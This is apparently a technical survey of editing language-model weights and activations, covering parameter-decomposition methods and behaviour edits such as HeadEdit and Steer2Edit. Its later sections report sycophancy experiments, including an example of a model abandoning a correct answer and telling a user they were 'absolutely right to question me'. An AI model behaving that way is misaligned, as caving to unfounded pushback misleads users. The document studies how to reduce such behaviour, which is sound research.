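An editor without an SAE for a model can still make a comparable edit from combinations of neurons. A fairer test would erase the same concepts with single neurons, groups of neurons and SAE features, editing the same matrices and tuning each method until it removes the same amount of knowledge. Any differences in damage to similar domains would then come from the choice between single neurons, groups and features.

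## Splitting the weight matrices into parts that can be edited

Suppose an SAE finds a golf feature in the output of an MLP. The feature is active on texts about Tiger Woods and on texts about golf courses. An editor who wants the model to forget only which sport Woods plays needs to know which weights turn a mention of Woods into the golf feature. The SAE can't show this, because it learns from vectors the layer has already computed. It would find the same feature whether one set of weights responds to both kinds of text or two separate sets write along the same direction. The feature's direction also doesn't show which weights in later layers use the feature.

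Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, published by an interpretability company, gives this as a reason to take apart the weights themselves. Parameter decomposition does so by writing each matrix as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ + Δ

Each term u_cv_cᵀ is a subcomponent that reads along v_c and writes along u_c, and Δ is the remainder of the weight matrix. If one subcomponent read the direction for Woods and wrote the direction for golf, an editor could delete it without changing the layer's response to golf courses.

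### Four demands on the subcomponents

Every matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this form. For example, if W doubles every vector in the plane, one decomposition has subcomponents that read along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has subcomponents that read along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both add up to W exactly, so the weights alone give no reason to prefer either, but the inputs can. If the layer only receives multiples of (0.6, 0.8) or of (−0.8, 0.6), the second decomposition needs one subcomponent for each input, while the first needs both.

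Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, started this line of work by asking for parts that add up to the original weights, are as simple as possible, and include as few as possible that matter for any one input. Each of their parts was as large as the whole model, which made the method very expensive. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use rank-one subcomponents instead and make four demands:

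- The subcomponents and Δ add up to the original weights, and Δ is small.
- The model needs as few subcomponents as possible for any one input.
- Removing unneeded subcomponents, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each subcomponent is simple.

There may be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

The third requirement matters most for editing. Suppose the outputs of two subcomponents cancel on some text. Removing both has no effect there, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents at once could classify both as unneeded. An editor who then deleted only one would change the model's output on that text.

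The third demand also rules out creating a separate set of weights for every training text, each producing the right output for that text but unrelated to how the model works. These weights would satisfy the second demand perfectly, but also turning on the weights for other texts would spoil the output.

Some early subcomponents did two unrelated jobs even though they were rank-one, depending on whether the input had a large positive or a large negative component along v_c. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than linearly with how often a subcomponent matters. The penalty is larger for one subcomponent that matters for half of all tokens than for two that matter for a quarter each, which favours splitting subcomponents.

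### Searching for removals that break the model

Their method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), trains a second network to estimate how much each subcomponent matters at each token. This estimate, the causal importance g_c, runs from 0 to 1. During training, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c

where r_c can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g_c = 1 always keeps its full strength, and one with g_c = 0 can have any strength. Δ always counts as unneeded. The training penalises the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the masked model.

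No one can try every combination of masks. An earlier method drew r_c at random, which can miss serious faults. Suppose 1,000 unneeded subcomponents each shift the score of some token by 0.01, half up and half down. Removing a random half of them typically changes the score by about 0.16, but removing exactly the 500 that raise the score lowers it by 5.

VPD therefore also chooses r_c by gradient ascent, to make the predictions as wrong as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without this search, training produced decompositions in which some choice of masks made the predictions worse than random. An unlimited search would be too strict, because the small shifts in the example could be ordinary interference from superposition, which is harmless unless someone removes exactly the wrong 500 subcomponents. When the researchers evaluate a decomposition, they use one set of r_c for a whole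 batch of texts, so that the search finds systematic faults rather than noise in a single text.

The method decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. It used 9,972 of the 38,912 subcomponents allowed, and each token needed 205 on average. Allowing more subcomponents hardly changed the number used. A larger SAE dictionary, by contrast, tends to split a broad feature into several narrow ones, so an editor has more features to find.

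The decomposition met the third demand only in part. The worst masks found with 20 steps of gradient ascent gave a KL divergence of 0.83, but this rose to 3.84 with 80 steps and 40.2 with 320. So removing certain sets of supposedly unneeded subcomponents ruins the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this may not matter much in practice, since an editor is unlikely to choose such a set by accident. That seems reasonable for an edit to one or two subcomponents, but less so for one that removes hundreds.

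Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance also raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about what the original model had reached after 12% of its training. This need not harm an edit, because the editor can change one term of the sum and keep all the others, including Δ. That avoids the reconstruction errors that PISCES introduces.

### Turning emoticons into surprised faces

Bushnaq and colleagues used the decomposition to make the model complete emoticons with the letter "o", as in the surprised face ":o". A colon usually isn't the start of an emoticon, so a rule based on single tokens wouldn't work. In the second MLP matrix of the third layer, they found six subcomponents that respond to the first character of emoticons and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere.

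They edited one of the six. If u and v are its write and read vectors, and û is the length-one direction that raises the score of "o" in the model's output matrix, the new weights are

W′ = W − (u + αû)vᵀ

This replaces uvᵀ with −αûvᵀ, where α sets the strength of the edit. This subcomponent's v·x is negative on emoticons, so the minus sign makes the layer add a positive amount of û.

The result is a rank-one edit like ROME's, except that it reuses a read direction the model already has. VPD doesn't train for this kind of edit, because its masks only weaken subcomponents and never make them write something new. On a text where v·x is small, the old vector u may not have affected the predictions, but a long vector along û still could.

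They measured side effects in two ways. The surrounding KL divergence covers the 20 tokens before and after each token where the subcomponent matters. The global KL divergence covers tokens where it doesn't matter, drawn from the whole dataset. For comparison, they trained LoRA updates to the same matrix on either 10 or 947 examples. Each example was an emoticon's first character with 20 tokens on either side. The training rewarded predicting "o" after that character and penalised changes to predictions at the other tokens.

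With 10 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects on surrounding text than the manual edit, but more on the global measure. With 947 examples, it had fewer on both. The 10-example result is consistent with overfitting, since LoRA was trained to preserve surrounding text but saw very little of it.

The comparison favors LoRA in one way, because Bushnaq and colleagues used the subcomponent to find LoRA's training examples. Without the decomposition, someone would have had to collect emoticons by other means. But the 947 examples contain about 39,000 tokens, while VPD trained on 13.1 billion. That much training is worthwhile only if the same decomposition is used for many edits.

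The measure of success is also narrow, because it averages the probability of "o" only over tokens where the edited subcomponent is active. Goodfire says the edited model turns all emoticons into shocked faces, but the measure leaves out any emoticons that only the other five subcomponents respond to.

Bushnaq and colleagues chose this task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons, and they call the example cherry-picked for that reason. The editing technique was also the first they tried. One layer lies between the edit and the output, so a write direction that avoids what this layer reads might cause fewer side effects.

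### Decomposing only what the target uses

An editor who wants to change one behaviour doesn't need a decomposition of the whole model. The obvious shortcut is to run the method only on texts that show the behaviour, but this produces subcomponents that are unsafe to remove. Consider this matrix, and suppose the target texts always produce the key p = (1, 0):

```
W = | 2  0 |
    | 0  1 |
```

The layer's output for p is (2, 0). A subcomponent with u = (2, 0) and v = (1, 0) reproduces it, but so does one with the same u and v = (1, 5), because p's second component is zero. If other text produces the key q = (0, 1), removing the subcomponent with v = (1, 0) leaves the output for q at (0, 1), while removing the one with v = (1, 5) changes it to (−10, 1).

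Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, solve this problem by training on two streams of text and using Δ as a catch-all. Their method is called targeted parameter decomposition, or tPD:

- On target text, a search weakens Δ and the unneeded subcomponents to do as much damage as possible, so the needed subcomponents have to produce the right output by themselves.
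- On ordinary text, Δ stays at full strength and can do most of the work.
- Needing a subcomponent counts against the decomposition on both kinds of text.

In the example, weakening the subcomponent with v = (1, 5) would change the output for q, so the method would have to count it as needed on ordinary text too. The subcomponent with v = (1, 0) can be weakened without changing that output, so the method doesn't have to count it there. Anything the model uses only on ordinary text goes into Δ, which can have any rank and doesn't count towards the number of subcomponents.

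### Erasing and swapping "np" and "pd"

Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a 12-layer model, similar in size to GPT-2 small, using just two target texts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". They found 248 subcomponents. Some mattered only for "np", some only for "pd", and some for both. A few of the shared subcomponents, such as those active at the start of every line, also mattered for a lot of other text.

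Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt completely suppressed that prompt's completion, and the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. Another test removed each subcomponent separately and recorded the 99th percentile of the divergence over more than 100,000 ordinary tokens. A comparison decomposition, run without the ordinary text and without Δ, reproduced the two completions correctly, but removing any of its subcomponents had large side effects.

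For the second edit, they tried to make the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". They chose two pairs of subcomponents in the same layer, one in the attention value matrix, which helps copy information from the library's name to the word "as", and the other in the second MLP matrix. Within each pair, they swapped the write directions and left the read directions unchanged.

The exchange also has to correct for the difference in strength between the two subcomponents. Suppose the "np" subcomponent has a reading of a on its own prompt and the "pd" subcomponent has a reading of b on its own prompt. Giving the "np" subcomponent the write vector (b/a)u_pd makes it write a × (b/a)u_pd = b·u_pd, which is what the "pd" subcomponent wrote for pandas before the exchange.

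The edited model made both wrong completions, including in ordinary code. The KL divergence was below 0.1 on most other tokens, even where the model predicts "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. This is good evidence that the subcomponents correspond to something real in the model, because training never included swapped write directions. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried the swap only on these two pairs, so they did not pick the best of many attempts.

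As the researchers acknowledge, the task was easy because the model had memorised two short, fixed sequences. A fact about a person is harder to specify, since it can be asked about in many ways. They compared tPD only with the version that lacks Δ, so it is unclear whether ROME or a small LoRA update would have done as well. They also did not test whether brief fine-tuning restores the completions.

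A method that edits attention could help separate two facts about the same subject, such as Watts Humphrey's employer and his birthplace, which ROME can't do. The tokens after his name carry information about which fact the prompt is about. An editor could use questions about his employer as the target and include questions about his birthplace in the other stream. No one seems to have tried this.

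### Choosing the target text

The target text determines how finely tPD divides the model. For the same two Python prompts, tPD found 77 subcomponents in the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, while their full decomposition uses 1,708. One reason is that two subcomponents can merge into one if they are always active together in a fixed proportion on the target text. Someone who needs to edit two things separately therefore has to include target texts in which only one of them occurs.

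Vigouroux and Sharkey also tried a much broader target, all the CSS code in the Pile, the model's training data. CSS is the language that sets the appearance of web pages. They recovered 1,638 subcomponents with about 7% of the computation the full decomposition took. A model made of these subcomponents alone still predicted CSS fairly well, with a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original model. The divergence was 2 or more on other programming languages and on English.

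Deleting all 1,638 might not erase CSS cleanly, because many of them also matter for other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey instead looked for subcomponents that are often active on CSS and rarely on anything else. One predicts units such as "px" after a number, and another responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. When they removed such subcomponents one at a time, the model's predictions for CSS got worse and its predictions for other languages did not change. They did not report an edit that completely removes the model's ability to write CSS.

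An erasure could also fail because the model has a redundant mechanism. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce the output, the requirement to use few subcomponents favours keeping one and leaving the other in Δ, where the editor won't find it. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested for this by removing each subcomponent twice, once from the full model and once from a model without Δ and the unneeded subcomponents. If the removal does much more damage in the second case, Δ or an unneeded subcomponent probably contains a backup. They found signs of backups for CSS but not for "np" or "pd". The test is informative for only a small fraction of subcomponents.

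### Tying each subcomponent to a feature

VPD and tPD learn from the model's final predictions. For a matrix in the middle of a large model, this signal must pass back through every later layer. ASPD (activation-supported parameter decomposition), which Cao and colleagues published in September 2026, learns from the matrix's own output.

The name refers to the way the method ties subcomponents to features. Ideally, Cao and colleagues would measure how removing each subcomponent affects each feature, and favour decompositions where each affects only a few. With 36,864 of both, that would take about 1.4 billion measurements at every training step. They use a shared list of gates instead. An encoder, like the one in an SAE, computes a list of feature strengths s from a residual-stream vector r at or near the matrix. Entry s_c has two uses:

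- A decoder uses s_c as the strength of feature c when it reconstructs r.
- Subcomponent c is on if s_c is above zero and off otherwise.

For an input x, the subcomponents then produce

ŷ = sum over the subcomponents that are on of u_c(v_c·x)

Training minimises ‖Wx − ŷ‖² + ‖r − r̂‖², where r̂ is the decoder's reconstruction of r. The first term, the local loss, trains the subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's output. The second trains the gates to describe features as well. On average, 32 subcomponents are active at each token.

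A transcoder is a special case of this method. Transcoders resemble SAEs, but they predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one vector. Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction that detects it and a decoder direction that it writes. If the encoder direction is v_c and the decoder direction is u_c, the feature is a rank-one subcomponent with a gate. The encoder direction then determines both whether the subcomponent is on and how strongly it acts, whereas ASPD learns the two separately. The transcoder also doesn't need the second term of the loss.

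### Why the gates don't protect an edit

Unlike VPD, ASPD doesn't require its subcomponents to add up to W, and its training doesn't test whether they are safe to remove. Removal can be unsafe because the gates exist only in the decomposition. Deleting subcomponent c means subtracting u_cv_cᵀ from W, which affects every input, including those for which the gate is off. For example, if a text has v_c·x = 0.5 and the gate is off, c contributes nothing in the decomposition, but deleting it changes the layer's output by −0.5u_c. The local loss doesn't discourage this, since v_c·x can take any value when the gate is off.

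When Cao and colleagues also trained their transcoder to withstand random removals, its edits became much less specific in GPT-2 and Qwen-3-8B, and its subcomponents became harder to interpret. But taking this training out of a version of VPD that also had the local loss made edits to Qwen less specific, so the training seems to help there. They did not add it to ASPD or try adversarial removals with the transcoder. They suggest that training for removals could make weights easier to edit, but leave the question open.

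### How edits can beat random ones and still be unspecific

To test edits, Cao and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the output of the matrix and picked a target feature from it. They estimated which subcomponents affect that feature most, deleted between one and 50 of them from W, and ran the edited model on a million tokens. The localisation score is the target's share of all changes in feature activations:

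localisation = change in target features / (change in target features + change in all other features)

A score of 1 means that only the target changed. Deleting large subcomponents has stronger effects than deleting small ones, so the paper also reports a ratio: the score divided by the score for deleting the same number of random subcomponents. The table shows the results for one attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. The columns for random edits are approximate, calculated by dividing each score by its ratio.

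| Method | One target: score | Ratio | Random edit | Several targets: score | Ratio | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.053 | 6.7 | 0.008 | 0.044 | 11.1 | 0.004 |
| Transcoder | 0.050 | 2.5 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 2.0 | 0.020 |
| VPD | 0.020 | 0.9 | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.8 | 0.021 |
| VPD with local loss | 0.021 | 1.1 | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.9 | 0.017 |

With ASPD, an edit aimed at one feature was 6.7 times as localised as a random edit, yet about 95% of the change was in other features. The random edit scored only about 0.008, so 6.7 times that is still only about 5% of the change.

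Another baseline is an edit that affects all active features equally. About 32 SAE features are active at a typical token, so such an edit would score about 1/32, or 0.03. ASPD's edits were less than twice as localised as that.

The ratio can also mislead in comparisons between methods. ASPD and the transcoder have almost the same scores, but ASPD's ratio is more than twice as high for one target and more than five times as high for several. Most of this difference comes from the denominator, because deleting random ASPD subcomponents was less localised than deleting random transcoder ones. Someone who wants to change one feature and leave the others alone would care about the score, which gives little reason to prefer ASPD here.

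The results for the other two models, again for one matrix and one target feature each, don't show a clear winner either. In GPT-2 small, the transcoder scored higher than ASPD (0.049 against 0.040), and the ratios were about equal. In Gemma-2-2B, the scores were 0.012 for the transcoder and 0.013 for ASPD, but the transcoder had the higher ratio (4.3 against 2.7).

A score of 0.05 may look worse than it is. If the target feature stands for golf, a good edit should probably also change features for golf clubs and tournaments, but the score counts these changes as side effects. The score is also too lenient because it ignores damage on tokens where no target feature is active. The test measures features at one matrix, not the model's predictions, so it can't replace the locality tests used for fact edits.

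### Did VPD get a fair test?

VPD's subcomponents in the larger models were also hard to interpret. Cao and colleagues showed a language model judge four texts on which one subcomponent was active and a fifth on which a different subcomponent was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. In Qwen, the judge was right 57% of the time for ASPD, 60% for the transcoder and 22% for VPD, compared with 20% for random guessing.

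Poor tuning could explain part of this. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that VPD is very sensitive to how strongly it is penalized for using many subcomponents, and that this penalty often has to be tuned for each model. Cao and colleagues started from the same value in all three models. They also tried adjusting it automatically during training, but VPD still did badly in both larger models. VPD's original results came from tuning it to decompose all the matrices of a small model together, which is a different task from decomposing one matrix of a large model.

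Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small at once, which produced 442,368 subcomponents. For the text about Mary and John's shopping trip, they deleted one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent from an attention head that helps the model avoid the repeated name, and the head's attention to that name fell sharply.

Decomposing the whole model also helps with the hardest check before an edit, finding out what later layers do with the written vector. Cao and colleagues score each pair of subcomponents by how well the first's write direction matches the second's read direction and how strongly the two act on the same tokens. For instance, a subcomponent in one MLP that responds to NBC, ABC and Fox feeds strongly into another that responds to news in general. An editor could use these scores to list the subcomponents likely to read a new write vector before changing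 any weights. However, the scores are averages over ordinary text, so they may miss a use that is rare or begins only after the edit.

### Cost, model size and evidence

| | VPD | tPD | ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 4 layers, 67 million parameters | 12 layers, 85 million parameters without embeddings | Qwen-3-8B, but only one matrix |
| What it decomposes | All 24 attention and MLP matrices, for all text | All attention and MLP matrices, for chosen text | One matrix, or all 72 in GPT-2 small |
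| Training | 13.1 billion tokens | About 7% of VPD's computation for CSS | 2 billion tokens |
| Edits | Emoticons completed with "o" | "np" and "pd" erased or swapped | Subcomponents deleted to change chosen features |
| Compared with | LoRA | The same method without Δ | Random deletions, a transcoder and VPD |

VPD takes more compute than the token counts suggest. Each training step runs the decomposed model several times, including for the search for harmful masks. VPD also needs a large network to estimate causal importance, whose published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it was built to analyse. ASPD needs neither the search nor this network, which is a large part of why it can handle a matrix in an 8-billion-parameter model.

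Methods that have been applied to larger models don't have better evidence for their edits. tPD has the cleanest result, but in a small model and on a target that was easy to isolate. ASPD has been applied to the largest model, but its main editing test provides little evidence about behaviour. Only VPD was compared with fine-tuning, which did better when given enough examples. None of the three papers reports editing a fact from CounterFact or ZsRE, so their results can't yet be compared directly with those of ROME, AlphaEdit or PISCES.

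## Changing general behaviours instead of single facts

An editor can change a fact by computing the key for its subject and choosing a new value. General behaviours, such as sycophancy (giving in when a user insists on a mistake) or calling a search tool for questions the model could answer alone, have no such key because they can occur in a conversation about anything. The editor has to define the target with examples instead, usually pairs of replies to the same prompt, one good and one bad.

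A behaviour is also rarely wrong in every case. A model that never calls tools fails at tasks that need them, and a model that never gives in to users who disagree with it rejects their correct objections too. A test therefore needs cases where the behaviour is correct as well as cases where it is a mistake.

### From examples to a direction

The simplest method is contrastive activation addition (CAA). The researcher runs the model on both texts of each pair, records the residual stream at one layer, and averages the differences:

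v = average over pairs of (h_good − h_bad)

Adding a multiple of v while the model runs steers it towards the good replies. Ostermann and colleagues note that averaging over many pairs gives a more robust vector than using a single pair.

Anything else that consistently differs between good and bad texts also ends up in v. If all the good texts end in "A" and all the bad ones in "B", v partly encodes the letter. Length, tone and authorship can get into v in the same way. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) avoids the letter problem in its CAA baseline by making both texts in a pair end with the same answer token.

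### HeadEdit: rescaling a few coordinates before the output

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, leave every layer alone and change only the final hidden state h. This is the vector that the unembedding matrix W_U, the model's output matrix, turns into a logit for each token. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on both replies of each pair, summarise each reply as one final-state vector, and subtract the good one from the bad one.
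2. Subtract the average difference from all of these, then find the r perpendicular directions along which the remainders vary most. These directions are the columns of V, and r is at most 8.
3. When the model is about to write the first token of its reply, replace h with h − αVVᵀh.
4. Multiply by W_U as usual. The logits change by −α(W_U V)(Vᵀh).

If h has a coordinate of 3 along one of the directions, α = 0.5 reduces it to 1.5, α = 1 removes it, and α = 2 turns it into −3. The correction depends on the prompt because Vᵀh does, whereas CAA adds the same vector every time. W_U only translates the change into token scores and plays no part in choosing V.

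HeadEdit is a form of steering because it leaves W_U unchanged. Replacing W_U with W_U(I − αVVᵀ) would make the edit permanent, but the edit would then apply to every token, and the experiments edited only the first.

Step 2 discards the average difference to remove what all pairs share, such as format and tone, but this can also remove part of the behaviour. CAA relies on the same kind of average, taken at an earlier point in the model. On the tool task, the top eight directions still contained 62% of the average difference's squared length in Qwen3-4B and 80% in Gemma-3-4B, but only 43% in Llama-3.2-3B. For Llama, He and colleagues therefore put the average back as one of the directions. With eight directions and α = 1, this raised the share of correct tool decisions from 65.6% to 66.8%.

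### Fewer tool calls, including needed ones

For the tool task, He and colleagues first had each model answer without tools. If the answer was right, they counted a tool as unnecessary for that model. When the model called one anyway, they paired the call with the model's direct answer.

The sycophancy experiments used trivia questions in which a user challenges a correct answer without evidence, suggests a wrong answer, or rejects the right one. The table includes LoRA-DPO, which fine-tunes the model to prefer the good reply in the same pairs.

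| Model | Method | Unneeded tool calls | Needed calls kept | Right tool decisions | Right answers under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 97.8% | 99.7% | 57.0% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | CAA | 97.7% | 99.6% | 57.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | HeadEdit | 52.9% | 80.9% | 66.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | LoRA-DPO | 92.8% | 99.6% | 59.2% | 53.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 32.2% | 42.2% | 52.0% | 25.3% |
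| Gemma-3-4B | CAA | 30.7% | 41.5% | 52.1% | 25.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HeadEdit | 18.8% | 38.7% | 54.9% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | LoRA-DPO | 23.2% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 100.0% | 98.3% | 63.2% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | CAA | 69.3% | 91.8% | 70.0% | 43.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HeadEdit | 68.3% | 86.6% | 67.0% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | LoRA-DPO | 99.0% | 95.3% | 61.6% | 61.0% |

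HeadEdit improved tool decisions in all three models, partly by making them call tools less in general. In Qwen, it prevented roughly 440 unneeded calls in the 2,250 test tasks, but also about 240 needed ones. The Gemma result is weaker than it looks because the edited model scored 54.9%, while calling a tool every time would have scored about 62%, the share of tasks that needed one.

LoRA-DPO did better than HeadEdit on sycophancy in every model, by a wide margin in Llama. HeadEdit's 1.4-point lead over CAA in Qwen could easily be chance, since the test set has only 200 base questions. Adding HeadEdit to the LoRA-DPO models, without new tuning, raised accuracy under pressure to 59.1% in Qwen and 38.9% in Gemma but lowered it to 58.5% in Llama.

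The sycophancy test has no cases where the user is right, so a model that never changed its answer would score very well. In each pair, the model being edited generated the bad reply and GPT-4.1-mini generated the good one, so V may partly capture differences between the two models' writing.

Editing only the first token suits tool use, where the opening of a reply often determines whether it is a tool call, but it may be less suitable for sycophancy. In one example, when a user questioned Gemma's correct answer, Afghanistan, the unedited model switched to Russia. With HeadEdit, the model first confirmed Afghanistan but then told the user they were "absolutely right to question me".

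Side effects on general ability were mostly small. The largest reported drop on the maths test MATH-500 was 5.2 points, for Qwen with the sycophancy setting. That is a lot for a change to one token. The same setting raised Qwen's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, by 3.8 points.

### Directions that predict a behaviour without controlling it

He and colleagues also tested whether any subspace that contains information about a behaviour can control it. They trained probes to predict whether a task needed a tool, using Qwen's state just before it replied. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random task that needs a tool above one that doesn't (guessing gives 0.5). The probes scored 0.94 using the whole state, 0.81 using the eight HeadEdit coordinates, and 0.71 using eight random directions.

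Random subspaces predicted behaviour better as they grew, but editing along them hardly changed the behaviour, even when He and colleagues scaled the edits to change the logits as much as HeadEdit's did. This is probably because, in a space with 2,560 dimensions, eight random directions contain on average only 0.3% of the squared length of any given direction. A probe can amplify this small component by giving it a large coefficient, but an edit that scales up the same eight directions mostly amplifies unrelated content. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) accordingly treats a representation that predicts a truth label as only a candidate place to intervene.

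### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use steering vectors to decide how to change the weights. At every layer, they compute one vector v for the attention output and one for the MLP output, each the average over replies that show the wanted behaviour minus the average over replies that don't. They then edit individual attention heads and MLP neurons. If W is the matrix through which a component writes into the residual stream, its edit is

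ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ, where v̂ = v/‖v‖ and k̂ = Wᵀv/‖Wᵀv‖

This is a rank-one edit like ROME's, but the read direction comes from the component instead of a fact's key. It picks out the inputs that already make the component write along v. Suppose the output for some input has a component s along v̂. Substituting k̂ into the formula shows that the edit changes s to

s (1 + λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖)

and leaves everything perpendicular to v̂ unchanged. So the edit works like a volume control on one part of each component's output.

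To set λ, Sun and colleagues compute g, the cosine between v and the component's output for its average input. Components with |g| below a threshold t stay as they are. The others get

λ = sign(g) · (|g| − t)/c

where the editor tunes t and c. With t = c = 0.2, a head with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1.5, one with g = −0.3 gets −0.5, and one with g = 0.1 gets no edit. The method therefore strengthens components that tend to write along v and weakens those that tend to write against it.

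For truthfulness, QwQ-32B labelled 408 of the model's answers to questions that invite common misconceptions as true or false. Sun and colleagues later repeated the edit with labels from Claude Opus 4.6, which disagreed on 66 of the answers. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Edit | Prefers the true answer | Common sense | Code | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 71.8% | 51.0% | 74.7% |
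| Steer2Edit, QwQ labels | 53.1% | 66.9% | 52.7% | 68.5% |
| Steer2Edit, Claude labels | 50.6% | 70.0% | 55.9% | 73.2% |

Relabelling about one answer in six lowered truthfulness by 2.5 points but prevented most of the loss in maths performance. When editing a behaviour, the choice of examples can matter as much as the details of the edit.

The truthfulness score only measures which of two given answers the model assigns a higher probability, so a broken model can score well. A version that edited components without a threshold scored 58.0% in Llama, higher than either edit in the table, but 0% on the other three tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that sparse edits are essential. That fits the results for Llama but not for Gemma-2-2B, where the version without a threshold did slightly better on both truthfulness (58.0% against 57.0%) and average ability (45.1% against 44.4%).

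They also shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, using the shortest and longest 5% of its solutions to school maths problems as examples. On MATH-500, the average length fell from 6,675 tokens to 4,045. Sun and colleagues describe accuracy as comparable, but their ablations suggest a large loss on harder questions. A variant with a different read direction hardly shortened the reasoning on MATH-500 (6,389 tokens) and scored 67.5% on GPQA, while the full method scored 42% to 44%. The choice of examples may partly explain this loss. The shortest solutions probably belong to the easiest problems, so the vector could represent how easy a problem is as much as how brief the reasoning should be.

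The truthfulness edits mostly fell on a few attention heads, while the reasoning-length edits were spread over MLP neurons in many layers. Sun and colleagues also report better trade-offs than three steering methods, including CAA. Their comparisons with other weight changes are less convincing. AlphaEdit left truthfulness at 39.9%, but they applied it to only one MLP layer. They also fine-tuned on only the good examples, while Steer2Edit used both good and bad ones.

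### Subtracting two fine-tunings

A third approach needs no activations. The editor fine-tunes one copy of the model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite. If τ₊ and τ₋ are the two task vectors, the edited weights are

W′ = W + β(τ₊ − τ₋)

where β sets the strength. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, control writing style in this way, using models trained on contrasting styles. Fierro and Roger (ICLR 2026) likewise subtract the weight changes of two opposed fine-tunings.

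The subtraction is meant to cancel what both copies learn. Suppose both learn to write short answers, which changes one weight by 3. A second weight changes by +1 in the copy that holds its ground and by −1 in the copy that gives in. Then τ₊ = (3, 1) and τ₋ = (3, −1). Their difference is (0, 2), which contains only the behaviour. Subtracting τ₋ alone would add (−3, 1) and push the model towards long answers. In practice, the cancellation is imperfect because two training runs can learn the same thing through different weights.

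Unlike HeadEdit and Steer2Edit, this method doesn't involve choosing a subspace, so the difference can have any rank and affect every layer. The number theory edit by Lei and colleagues also added a task vector, but only one, and only in selected layers.

*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) tests the side effects of subtracting a single task vector from robot-control models. In one comparison, subtracting a task's vector lowered success on that task to 0% and left a control task at 100%, while adding the same vector left the first task at 50%. The direction of the change therefore mattered, not just its size. In another group of tasks, however, performance on the controls averaged only 61.7%, and edits that failed to suppress their target had inflated that average. Task vectors for ten skills in the first group were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.01,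 so an editor can't infer from small overlaps between task vectors alone that an edit will leave other tasks unaffected.

### Behaviours that move together

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, asked whether overlap between subspaces predicts spillover. They divided sycophancy into five categories by the subject of the user's statement: geography, history, maths, science and opinion. For each category, they took the differences between activations on matched prompts and found the two directions along which these varied most. If the columns of B and B′ are two such pairs of perpendicular directions, each of length one, then

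overlap = ‖BᵀB′‖² / 2

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical planes and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two planes in three dimensions that meet at right angles share one direction, so their overlap is 0.5.

Before measuring overlap, Sharma and colleagues removed two directions that tracked whether the model agreed or disagreed, since these would make all the categories look alike. They then removed each category's subspace from the activations eight layers from the end and measured how the model's preference for the sycophantic label changed. The table shows these changes for Gemma-2-9B in units of log probability. A change of −3 divides the odds of the sycophantic label by about 20.

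| Sycophancy about | Geography removed | History removed | Maths removed | Science removed | Opinion removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | +1.29 | −2.57 | −3.73 | +0.14 | −7.55 |
| History | +1.01 | −3.06 | −3.84 | −0.20 | −7.82 |
| Maths | +1.41 | −2.48 | −3.72 | +0.25 | −7.41 |
| Science | +1.24 | −2.40 | −3.15 | +0.40 | −7.13 |
| Opinion | +2.31 | −1.69 | −2.27 | +1.72 | −8.28 |

Removing the opinion subspace changed sycophancy about geography almost as much as sycophancy about opinions. Removing the geography subspace made the model more sycophantic on every subject. In Llama-3-8B, removing the opinion subspace affected sycophancy about opinions less than it affected sycophancy in any other category.

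Overlap predicted these effects poorly. In Gemma, maths and science had an overlap of 0.84. Removing the maths subspace lowered sycophancy about science by 3.15, but removing the science subspace raised sycophancy about maths by only 0.25. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't explain such differences.

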